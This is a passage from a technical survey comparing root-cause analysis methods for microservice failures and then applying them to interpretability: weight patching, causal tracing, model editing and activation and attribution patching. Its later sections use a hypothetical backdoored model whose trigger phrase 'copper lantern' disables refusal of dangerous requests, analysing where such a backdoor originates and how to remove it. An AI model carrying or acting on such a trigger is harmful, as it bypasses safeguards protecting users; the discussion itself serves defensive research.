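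BARO replaces the average with the median, and the standard deviation with the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. This helps when the alarm comes late and the first minutes of the failure end up in the "normal" data, because a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation but hardly change the interquartile range. BARO also estimates when the failure started, whereas CIRCA, RCD and NSigma must be given that time.

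Neither NSigma nor BARO tests whether a service's own behaviour changed. Both assume that the root cause is the metric that moved furthest from normal. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) shows how this can fail even when every metric has a sensible scale. Suppose a service calls a backend $k$ times in a row for each request, and each call becomes slower by $\Delta$. The caller then slows by $k\Delta$. If the calls vary independently, the caller's normal variation is only $\sqrt{k}$ times that of one call, so its score is $\sqrt{k}$ times the backend's. With four calls per request, the caller scores twice as high as the backend, even though the backend is the faulty service.

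Pham's remedy, a method called CIE, separates each service's internal metrics, such as processor and memory use, from its external metrics, such as latency and error rate, which its callers can see. Faults should spread between services only through external metrics, so the faulty service should look abnormal in both groups, while a service affected by another's fault should look abnormal only in its external metrics. CIE takes each service's highest plain score in each group and ranks the services by the sum of the two.

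Pham tested CIE on 735 injected failures in three demonstration systems. CIE ranked the faulty service first in 68% of them, averaged over 11 types of fault, compared with 56% for CIRCA, 35% for RCD, 29% for BRCD and 19% for BARO. It took about 8 milliseconds per failure, while CIRCA took 13.6 seconds. Combining external and internal metrics helps, because when Pham gave CIE the same interquartile scaling as BARO, it still reached 65%, compared with 54% for external metrics alone and 15% for internal metrics alone.

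The twelve competing methods in the comparison did not include NSigma, so it is unclear how much of CIE's lead over BARO a simple score based on standard deviations would also achieve. Pham chose CIE's settings based on the same failures used to test it. The assumption about internal metrics fails in about a third of the cases, for instance because retries raise a healthy service's processor use.

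### Accuracy against random guessing

Pham and colleagues also tested 21 root-cause methods in their 2024 study, along with a baseline that picks services at random. The table shows some of the results for two demonstration systems, Online Boutique, which has 12 services, and the train-booking application Train Ticket, which has 64. Each figure is the average of the top-1 to top-5 accuracies, averaged over five types of injected fault. Top-5 accuracy, for example, is the share of failures for which a method ranks the faulty service among its first five candidates.

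| Method | Online Boutique | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, failure time given 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.07 | – |
| PC algorithm with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.25 | – |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In most combinations, learning a graph and then running PageRank or a random walk on it did little or no better than guessing. The two methods at the bottom of the table, which use no graph, did best on both systems. The last column shows that an error of one minute in the failure's start time reduced both CIRCA and NSigma to the level of random choice.

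CIRCA's good score is weaker evidence for conditional testing than it appears. Pham and colleagues had no call graph, so they used the PC algorithm to learn a graph for CIRCA. If the learned graph gives a metric no parents, CIRCA's regression predicts the metric's normal average, and CIRCA gives the metric the same score as NSigma does. CIRCA might therefore have succeeded largely because it behaved like NSigma, which scored higher on both systems.

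On simulated data, by contrast, the better method depended on the kind of fault. On 10-node data from RCD's own generator, RCD scored 0.89 and NSigma 0.21. On 10-node data from CIRCA's generator, RCD scored 0.28 and NSigma 0.88. RCD's generator changes how a node responds while keeping its values between 0 and 5, so a fault need not produce an extreme value. CIRCA's generator adds a shock to one node. Faults in the demonstration systems mostly resemble this shock, which favours NSigma.

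### Why easy benchmarks misled

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this further in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* with a deliberately crude method called SimpleRCA. It raises an alert for a service when a metric passes a threshold, latency reaches, say, three times its normal level, or words such as "ERROR" appear unusually often in the logs. It then picks the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

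SimpleRCA had a higher top-1 accuracy than the leading method on seven of eleven public datasets. On one set of Train Ticket failures, it scored 0.83 and BARO 0.50. BARO uses only metrics, while SimpleRCA can also use logs and traces, so the comparison was not entirely even. But SimpleRCA also beat Nezha, which uses all three, on one dataset (0.93 to 0.87) and came close on another (0.91 to 0.93). It lost clearly to Eadro, a trained neural network, on two datasets (0.81 to 0.99 and 0.83 to 0.97). Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's lead to the similarity between the failures in its training and test data.

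To explain SimpleRCA's success, they sorted the 737 failures in these datasets by where the symptoms appeared. In 68% of the failures, only the service with the injected fault showed a strong symptom, and in 18% no service did. Only 14% had stronger symptoms in another service, the situation causal methods are meant to handle. On six of the eleven datasets, SimpleRCA's top-1 accuracy equals the share of failures confined to the faulty service, to two decimals. Some agreement is expected because both figures depend on similar thresholds, but such a close match leaves little for causal analysis to add.

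Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 that noticeably reduced the success rate or speed that users experienced. Most of the others had no visible effect, for example, because an overload was too weak, because it was so strong that the operating system stopped the program causing it, or because the fault was in code that no request reached.

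On this benchmark, eleven published methods had an average top-1 accuracy of 0.21. MicroRCA, which uses a random walk, came first with 0.37, followed by BARO with 0.36. SimpleRCA, which counts alerts, fell to 0.28, confirming that the service with the most alerts was no longer a reliable guide. But its top five candidates included the faulty service 80% of the time, more often than any other method's.

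Accuracy depended strongly on the type of fault. BARO was almost perfect when a service ran out of memory, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.95. When the network corrupted data, the best method reached only 0.40, and nearly every method scored close to zero when a service's clock was wrong. Some faults stop a service from producing events. Nezha assumes that faults increase the number of events, so it classifies a stopped service as normal.

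The eleven methods did not include CIRCA or RCD, so the benchmark shows that loudness is an unreliable sign in harder cases, but not whether testing for mechanism change would work better.

### Rankings that change between systems

In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) asked whether a method that wins on average also wins on each system. They ran 16 methods, including simple rules and standard baselines, on 11 systems or traffic scenarios from three benchmark families. Of 23 pairs of published methods, 7 changed order on at least one system.

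Hu and colleagues separated most of the stable leads from the unstable ones by comparing each average lead with its spread, meaning how much the lead varied from system to system. Of the 15 leads larger than their spread, 14 held on every system, while 6 of the 8 smaller ones reversed on at least one. Published leaderboards usually give the average lead but not the spread.

BARO's top-1 accuracy fell from 0.74 on one collection of Online Boutique failures to 0.14 on a second collection from the same application, and from 0.85 to 0.07 on the shopping application Sock Shop. CIRCA stayed at 0.67 on Online Boutique and rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on Sock Shop. The second collection recorded disk activity, which the first did not, and BARO usually ranked the database's disk activity first whatever the fault was. BARO still placed the faulty service among its first three candidates in 88% of the Online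 Boutique failures and 96% of the Sock Shop failures.

An example from Pham shows how such a metric can dominate BARO's ranking. In Online Boutique, the email service's latency was almost constant before a failure, so its interquartile range was near zero. A rise from 4.6 to 5.0 ms then gave it a score of $4.6 \times 10^{14}$, far above the $5.1 \times 10^{9}$ of the disk metric at fault. The plain score with standard deviations put the faulty service first. This agrees with the audit, where ranking by the largest plain score reached 0.78 on the second Online Boutique collection and 0.84 on Sock Shop.

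Results also depended on the format of the data and the version of the software. One benchmark provides its metric tables both as a raw export with hundreds of columns and in a reduced form. On Sock Shop, CIRCA led RCD by 0.32 with the reduced tables but trailed it by 0.10 with the raw ones. Hu and colleagues also found that CausalRCA failed without an error message when they ran it with a newer version of a software library. It returned the metrics in the order of the input file, and the benchmark would have scored that list as a normal ranking.

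### Services without traces

Methods that build their graph from traces can't identify a service as the source of a fault if it has no traces. Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *TORAI*, call such services blind spots and found them in all three of their test systems: 4 of 11 services in Online Boutique, 37 of 64 in Train Ticket, and every service in Sock Shop. Although these services are missing from the call graph, they still produce metrics and logs.

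TORAI therefore works without a call graph. It first gives each service separate severity scores for metrics, logs and traces, using zero for any missing source. It then groups services with similar scores and ranks the groups by severity. Within each group, it ranks the services with a search like RCD's. Finally, it uses the median and interquartile range to score the individual metrics, logs and traces of the leading services, to suggest what went wrong there.

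On 270 injected failures, TORAI's top-1 accuracy was 0.83 on Online Boutique, 0.84 on Sock Shop and 0.77 on Train Ticket. It also ranked the root cause among its top three candidates in all ten real incidents the team examined. The closest competitors were CIRCA on Sock Shop, with 0.74, and BARO on Train Ticket, with 0.69. BARO's figures for Online Boutique are probably a copying error. They are identical to its Train Ticket figures for every type of fault, but Hu and colleagues measured very different accuracies for BARO on the two systems.

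Pham and colleagues also tested parts of TORAI separately. Ranking services by average severity, with no causal analysis, scored 0.82, 0.80 and 0.71 on the three systems. The causal search alone scored 0.63, 0.39 and 0.10. Adding the causal search to the severity ranking raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.06. TORAI always ranks a more severe group above a less severe one, so the causal search can't move a faulty service to the top if its weak symptoms put it in a lower group.

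## What the origin of a behaviour can mean in a trained network

CIRCA and RCD look for the service whose response to its inputs has changed. If a developer compares a harmless prompt with one that produces a harmful answer, and both go through the same weights, no component of the language model counts as a root cause under this definition, because each one still responds to its inputs in the same way.

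### Why fixed weights clear every component

The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A root cause is a node that departs from its normal response to its inputs.
2. As long as the weights stay fixed, each component computes the same function of its inputs on every prompt.
3. So no component responds abnormally to the prompt that produces the harmful answer, and none of them is a root cause.
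4. Component outputs differ between the two runs only because the prompts differ, so a search that follows the differences backwards ends at the prompt.

The second premise is a common starting point in research on transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for example, treats a transformer as a structural causal model, in which varying outside conditions determine every internal value. For a language model, the outside condition is the text it reads, which in a long answer includes the words it has already written. If the software chose one of those words at random, the search for a behaviour's origin may end at that choice instead of at the prompt.

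CIRCA's score leads to the same conclusion. CIRCA has to estimate a service's normal response with a regression, but researchers know the exact function of a network component because they have the weights. The difference between predicted and actual output is therefore zero for every component on every prompt. A regression fitted only to harmless prompts would show differences on the harmful prompt, but these would be errors of the regression.

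The first premise is easier to dispute. Suppose a checkout service crashes on any order with a quantity of zero, but nobody places such an order for a year. When someone finally does, the service crashes. Its mechanism has not changed, yet any engineer would look for the fault in the checkout code, not in the order, because it is clear what a checkout service should do with such an order.

A backdoor is a dormant fault of the same kind, but nobody has specified what an individual attention head should do with a trigger phrase. Locating the fault inside the model therefore requires another standard of comparison.

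### Five standards applied to one backdoor

Imagine a model that refuses dangerous requests unless the prompt contains the phrase "copper lantern". Three components produce the harmful answer:

- An early neuron becomes active when it reads the phrase.
- A middle attention head carries this signal to the end of the prompt, but only if the request is dangerous.
- A late MLP block reacts to the signal by adding 5 points to the score of the harmful answer. Without these points, refusal would lead by 3.

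The table shows where the behaviour originates under five different standards.

| The origin is ... | Component in the example | The result also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| the component whose weights changed between two models | Middle head | which model serves as the reference |
| the component that receives the most unusual input | Late block | which prompts count as usual |
| the first component that computes the decisive feature | Early neuron | which feature counts as decisive |
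| the component whose removal stops the behaviour | All three | whether other components can take over |
| the place where a repair works | All three, and possibly others | the kind of repair |

**Changed weights.** The original definition of a root cause still applies when comparing two models. The choice of model serves as RCD's F-node, which is 0 for the earlier model and 1 for the one with the backdoor. A component whose weights changed can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the earlier model already recognized the phrase, perhaps from a song title, and could already write the harmful words, perhaps for a villain in a story. The attacker's fine-tuning only taught the head to connect the phrase to those words, so the head is the origin.

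However, the attacker could have reached the same final weights from a different model, one that had the head but lacked the neuron. The neuron is the origin relative to that model. The final weights alone are therefore not enough to identify the origin.

**Unusual inputs.** "Copper" and "lantern" are ordinary words, so the early neuron receives mostly ordinary inputs, while the late block receives a very rare signal. But a victim in the web shop also receives unusual inputs, as the healthy checkout service does when the payment service is slow, so this standard does not distinguish root causes from victims.

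If the decisive feature is the presence of the phrase, the early neuron computes it first. The middle head is the first to compute it if the feature is instead the combination of the phrase and a dangerous request. Both descriptions of the backdoor are correct. A developer looking for the trigger would prefer the first description, while one looking for where the model stops refusing would prefer the second.

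**Removal.** Removing the late block makes refusal win by 3 points. Removing the neuron or the head has the same effect, because the block then receives no signal. Removal therefore can't distinguish the source of a signal from the components that pass it on. It can also miss a component. If a second head carries a copy of the signal and the late block needs only one copy, removing either head alone changes nothing. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair, in which the rest of the network makes up for a missing part.

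A developer could repair the failure by silencing the neuron, retraining the head or rewriting the late block. They could also train another block, in the last layer, to add 3 points to refusal whenever it detects the signal. This would work even though that block had no part in the failure, because the harmful answer leads by only 2 points.

Of the five, only the comparison of two models can find a mechanism change. This comparison is harder in practice than in the example because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights a little, so researchers have to measure how much each change matters.

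### Weight Patching

Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching in April 2026. It requires two models with the same architecture, typically a base model and a version with further training. The researchers give both models the same prompt, copy only one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, and check how far this moves the base model towards the trained one.

Weight Patching copies a component's weights, so a component with unchanged weights always scores zero. Activation patching copies a component's output instead, and can give a high score to a head that only passes on signals from earlier components.

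Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, for example to an instruction to answer in capital letters. Whether a model obeys becomes clear only over a whole answer, so they needed a measure inside the network. They constructed it as follows:

1. Run the trained model on several hundred prompts that contain the instruction, and on the same prompts without it.
2. At a chosen token position, subtract the second residual stream from the first, and average the differences. This gives one direction per layer.
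3. Add each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream, and keep the one that best restores instruction following. This is the anchor direction $v$.

If $z(x \mid M)$ is the residual stream of model $M$ on prompt $x$ at the chosen layer and position, the measure is its similarity to the anchor direction:

$$F(M, x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x \mid M),\, v\big)$$

The score of a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

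$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{trained}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}$ is the base model with component $c$'s weights copied from the trained model. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after copying one neuron's weights, that neuron scores 0.2.

For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copy all its input and output weights. For an attention head, they copy only the query weights, which determine what it looks for, and the output weights, which determine what it writes. In many newer models, several heads share the remaining weights, so copying them would alter more than one head. The head scores therefore do not reflect any changes that training made to these shared weights.

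Testing every neuron in this way takes too long. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A first-order approximation multiplies the change in each weight by the sensitivity of $F$ to that weight:

$$F(M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

The sum runs over the copied weights, and $\Delta\theta_p$ is the difference between the trained and the base value of weight $p$. Dividing by the same gap as before gives the approximate score. This shortcut reduced the time from 20 days to 28 seconds.

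Approximation reduces accuracy, especially in larger models. The table shows how many top-ranked components the exact and approximate methods share, averaged over six kinds of instruction.

| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% |

### From early neurons to late ones

For the capital-letters instruction, Weight Patching gave high scores mainly to neurons in shallow layers, while activation patching gave higher scores to attention heads and neurons in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which shallow neurons are the source of the instruction signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into words.

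The researchers tested this interpretation by disabling and transferring components. When they disabled a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest, the model largely stopped following the instruction, but transferring only those heads from the trained model to the base model helped little. Disabling the shallow neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest did greater damage, and transferring them restored much more of the behaviour. One would expect this pattern if the heads pass on a signal that the neurons create.

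But part of the sequence results from how the experiment was set up. Components after the anchor layer cannot affect the anchor measure, so Sun and colleagues assigned them to the execution stage in advance and scored them by their effect on the next token. The experiment could therefore show that sources lie in the shallow layers rather than the middle ones, but it could not have detected a source near the end of the network.

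The two methods' rankings had little direct overlap, so Sun and colleagues also looked for a connection between them. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, they traced which earlier neurons had changed in a way that supported the head's input, then compared these neurons with the ones Weight Patching had found.

| Model | Average overlap over the 20 heads | Overlap for the best-matching head |
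|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 37% | 54% |

Two random selections would share almost no neurons, since even the smallest of these models has more than 229,000. But some agreement is built into the comparison, because the neuron rankings depend mostly on the approximation, and the tracing step also multiplies weight changes by gradients derived from the anchor measure.

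Weight Patching can also miss changes that work only together. Suppose training created both the neuron that detects "copper lantern" and the head that carries its signal. Each would score close to zero when copied into the base model alone, because the signal has no effect without the head and the head has no signal to carry without the neuron. Sun and colleagues saw a related effect among the shallow neurons. Disabling a fairly small group could make the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it.

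It is not yet known whether the sequence holds for unsafe behaviour. Sun and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction from a standard test set, which they chose because the anchor direction worked well enough for them. For a backdoor, the obvious anchor would be the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, but a developer who hasn't found the trigger can't compute it.

The results also depend on which two models are compared, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. If the base model already had the behaviour, the two models don't differ in that respect, and there is no difference to trace. The developer would then have to find an earlier version without the behaviour, and could afterwards extend the search to the training data.

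### Whether localization shows where to edit

Long before Weight Patching, researchers used repairs to check where a method had located a fact. If the method pointed to a certain layer, and editing that layer changed the fact, they took this as evidence for the location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the location a method finds is related to how well editing there works.

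The study located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "Paris is located in", the method adds random noise to the vectors for "Paris" until the model no longer predicts "France". It then restores the outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks (five in this study) to their values from the run without noise. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability of "France" that this recovers.

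The researchers edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

Hase and colleagues applied both methods to 652 facts known to GPT-J, trying the edits at nine of its 28 layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

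The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had located a fact added almost nothing to what the choice of layer already explained.

A weakness of these percentages is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' wider experiments are more convincing. They tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

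Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, which can differ from where an edit can change the model's answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others.

Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026) made a similar comparison for masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo moved an edit covering four layers through the network, recorded how often it succeeded at each position, and compared these success rates with the tracing effects for the same layers.

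In the model LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects were small. In DiffuGPT-m, a small model, tracing effects peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first.

On Dream, two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLP blocks, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing. Dream's low figure therefore does not seem to be an artifact of causal tracing. This agreement doesn't prove the location correct, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out.

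LLaDA's 0.98 is also compatible with the earlier result, because Park and Jo averaged over many facts and then compared layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts within a layer. Averages can reveal a region that is generally good for editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that layers and word positions with stronger average tracing effects gave better edits.

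A developer explaining one harmful behaviour needs an answer for that particular case, and individual cases vary widely. For each of 82 facts, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) looked for the layer at which an edit made in English best matched the edit needed for the same fact in Hindi. The best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and the most common one was best for only 27 facts.

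### Whether a successful edit shows the origin

Even an edit that works perfectly may be weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, began with an apparently clear case. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones. They then added a "truthful" direction to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. The model's answers became more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

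Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with the best edit they could find by training, still restricted to the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one trained without the restriction, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective on their own. None of the five had an accurate classifier. The selected heads had looked special mainly because the first kind of edit was weak.

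The result may not carry over fully to backdoors. Truthfulness is a broad tendency that a model can probably express in many ways, and a trained edit can add new behaviour as well as change existing behaviour. A backdoor response tied to one phrase might offer fewer places to intervene. But individual facts are narrow too, and *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports almost perfect success in changing them by fine-tuning nearly any module in any layer of three language models.

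Location can still affect how well a repair holds up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a reply to Hase and colleagues, distinguishes components that supply a fact from those that convert it into the required output. Edits to the converting components were less robust, because the fact remained in the network and could come out in another format. Edits to the supplying components kept the fact from entering the residual stream.

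The same could happen with the "copper lantern" backdoor. If a developer retrains the late block to stop writing the harmful words, the signal still reaches the end of the prompt. Another component might then act on it, for instance when the user asks for the answer in a different language. Silencing the early neuron would prevent this if no other component detects the phrase.

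## Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching swaps a component's output between two runs of a model to see whether the answer changes. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient, which is much faster but sometimes badly wrong.

### The procedure

In the imagined "copper lantern" backdoor, the phrase makes a late MLP block add 5 points to the score of a harmful answer that would otherwise trail refusal by 3. A researcher who knows the trigger could look for the components involved by following the steps that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

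1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. Both might ask for the same dangerous recipe, one with the words "copper lantern" and the other with "copper kettle".
2. Choose a metric, such as the logit of the harmful answer minus the logit of refusal. It is 2 in the harmful run and −3 in the reference run.
3. Run the model on the reference prompt and store every component's output.
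4. Run it on the trigger prompt, but replace one component's output with the stored one. All later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
5. Record the metric, and repeat step 4 for the next component.

The usual score is the recovered fraction, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{original}}}$$

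Here $M_{\text{original}}$ is the metric in the run that receives the patch, and $M_{\text{source}}$ is the metric in the run that supplies the stored output. If these are 2 and −3, and patching one head lowers the metric from 2 to 1, the recovered fraction is $(1-2)/(-3-2) = 0.2$. A negative value means the patch moved the metric away from its source value, which happens with heads that normally suppress the behaviour.

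Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large parts first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then single heads or neurons. The last step is path patching, in which the patched output reaches only one chosen later component. This can show whether head A affects the answer only through block B, or affects it directly while B amplifies its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

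### Removing a component or adding one

The procedure above puts normal values into the harmful run, which removes a component's part in the failure. Researchers can also put values from the harmful run into the reference run, which adds it. Removal tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and addition tests whether it is sufficient. (The literature calls removal "noising" and addition "denoising", because the behaviour under study is usually a correct answer.)

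The two directions can give opposite results. If two heads carry the "copper lantern" signal and the late block needs only one, removing either one alone changes nothing, but adding one to the reference run produces the harmful answer. If the block needs both heads, the results are reversed. The table shows the metric after each patch, where positive values mean a harmful answer.

| Patch | Either head is enough | The block needs both heads |
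|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the harmful run | 2 | −3 |
| Add one head to the reference run | 2 | −3 |
| Remove both heads from the harmful run | −3 | −3 |
| Add both heads to the reference run | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who only removes single heads would therefore miss both heads in the first case, and one who only adds single heads would miss both in the second.

Addition, like removal, can give full credit to a component that only passes a signal on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output restores the answer, even if the words and the head's output stay wrong, because the stored value already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, adding the late block's output to the "copper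 kettle" run produces the harmful answer without the early neuron that detects the trigger.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate patched run for each component. Testing all 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL on one pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs and 1,200 patched ones. Testing each head separately at 20 token positions takes 24,000 patched runs. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components are tested.

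The method follows from a Taylor expansion. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's output $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to this output. The true effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ contains the metric's sensitivity to a tiny change in each entry of $a$. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how these sensitivities themselves change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, as the fast version of Weight Patching does for changes in weights:

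$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

If a head's output has two entries that change by 2 and −1, and the metric's sensitivities to them are 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. A single backward pass, as used in training, gives the sensitivities for all components.

The estimate is accurate if the metric responds to the patch almost in a straight line. For an example where it doesn't, let the metric be a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

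$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a patch moves the input from 8 to −8. The slope at 8 is 0.000335, so the predicted change is $-16 \times 0.000335 \approx -0.005$. The true change is −0.999, about 186 times as large. A researcher who trusted the estimate would dismiss a component that reverses the outcome. Taking the slope from the other run wouldn't help, because it is the same at −8.

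Choosing probability as the metric can create this problem. If a model has two possible answers, the probability of one is the sigmoid of their logit difference, and the sigmoid is flat where the model is confident. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids the sigmoid, but flat regions can also occur inside the network, because attention heads use a similar function, the softmax, to distribute their attention among earlier tokens.

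### How large the errors are, and a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching against exact patching for fourteen combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were recalling a fact, choosing a number larger than an earlier one, and completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". For the five components with the largest true effects, as measured by exact patching, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the smallest and largest true effects.

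Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component. In three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the component's own curve gave errors above 750%.

Their correction therefore adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ for the whole network. Calculating the full Hessian would be far too expensive, but its product with $\delta$ takes only one extra backward pass. For large patches, they divide the change into several equal steps and recompute both terms at each step. Applied to the sigmoid, the corrections give:

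| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.005 |
| One-step correction | −0.048 |
| Five-step correction | −0.949 |
| True change | −0.999 |

The table below shows the errors that Zhang and Wang report for some of their models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
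| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The one-step correction doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single step. On factual recall, even five steps removed little of the error. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the path between the two activations, left almost the same error on Gemma-2-2B (40.6%). In theory, both methods approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so curvature may not explain all of the remaining error.

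Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score for the sigmoid is about 8. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that far off.

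For example, one attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

However, the correction takes two backward passes for each head on each prompt, by Zhang and Wang's count. Patching the head exactly takes one forward pass, so it should be a less compute-intensive way to check a flagged head.

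### Learning the error from a few exact patches

A method from October 2026 does use exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, exploits this as follows:

1. Estimate all effects with attribution patching and divide the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates.
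2. Patch a small sample from each group exactly, and take the median error.
3. Add this median to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

If the sampled estimates are typically 0.03 too low, for example, every unmeasured estimate rises by 0.03.

The researchers tested Guided-AP on single MLP layers, using 256 exact patches per layer. For comparison, an MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. The baseline used the same computing time to run exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, and left the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than the baseline's on Gemma-2-9B, and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B.

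The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Guided-AP helps fault localization less than one would expect from these figures, because both it and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction mainly improves the estimates for thousands of minor neurons, which matters more for measuring their combined effect than for finding the neuron most likely to be responsible.

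Attribution patching also often makes similar errors for the same component across prompts of the same kind, such as underestimating its effect. A researcher can therefore measure a component's average error on some prompts and use it to correct the component's average estimated effect on new ones. This correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models on factual recall, but raised it by 52% in one of them on the names task. The researchers link the increase to the choice of calibration measurements, which favoured components with large estimates.

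### Close agreement in one robot model, almost none in another

Attribution patching can work well in one model and fail in a similar one, as Wulff and Cangelosi found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). They studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of movements.

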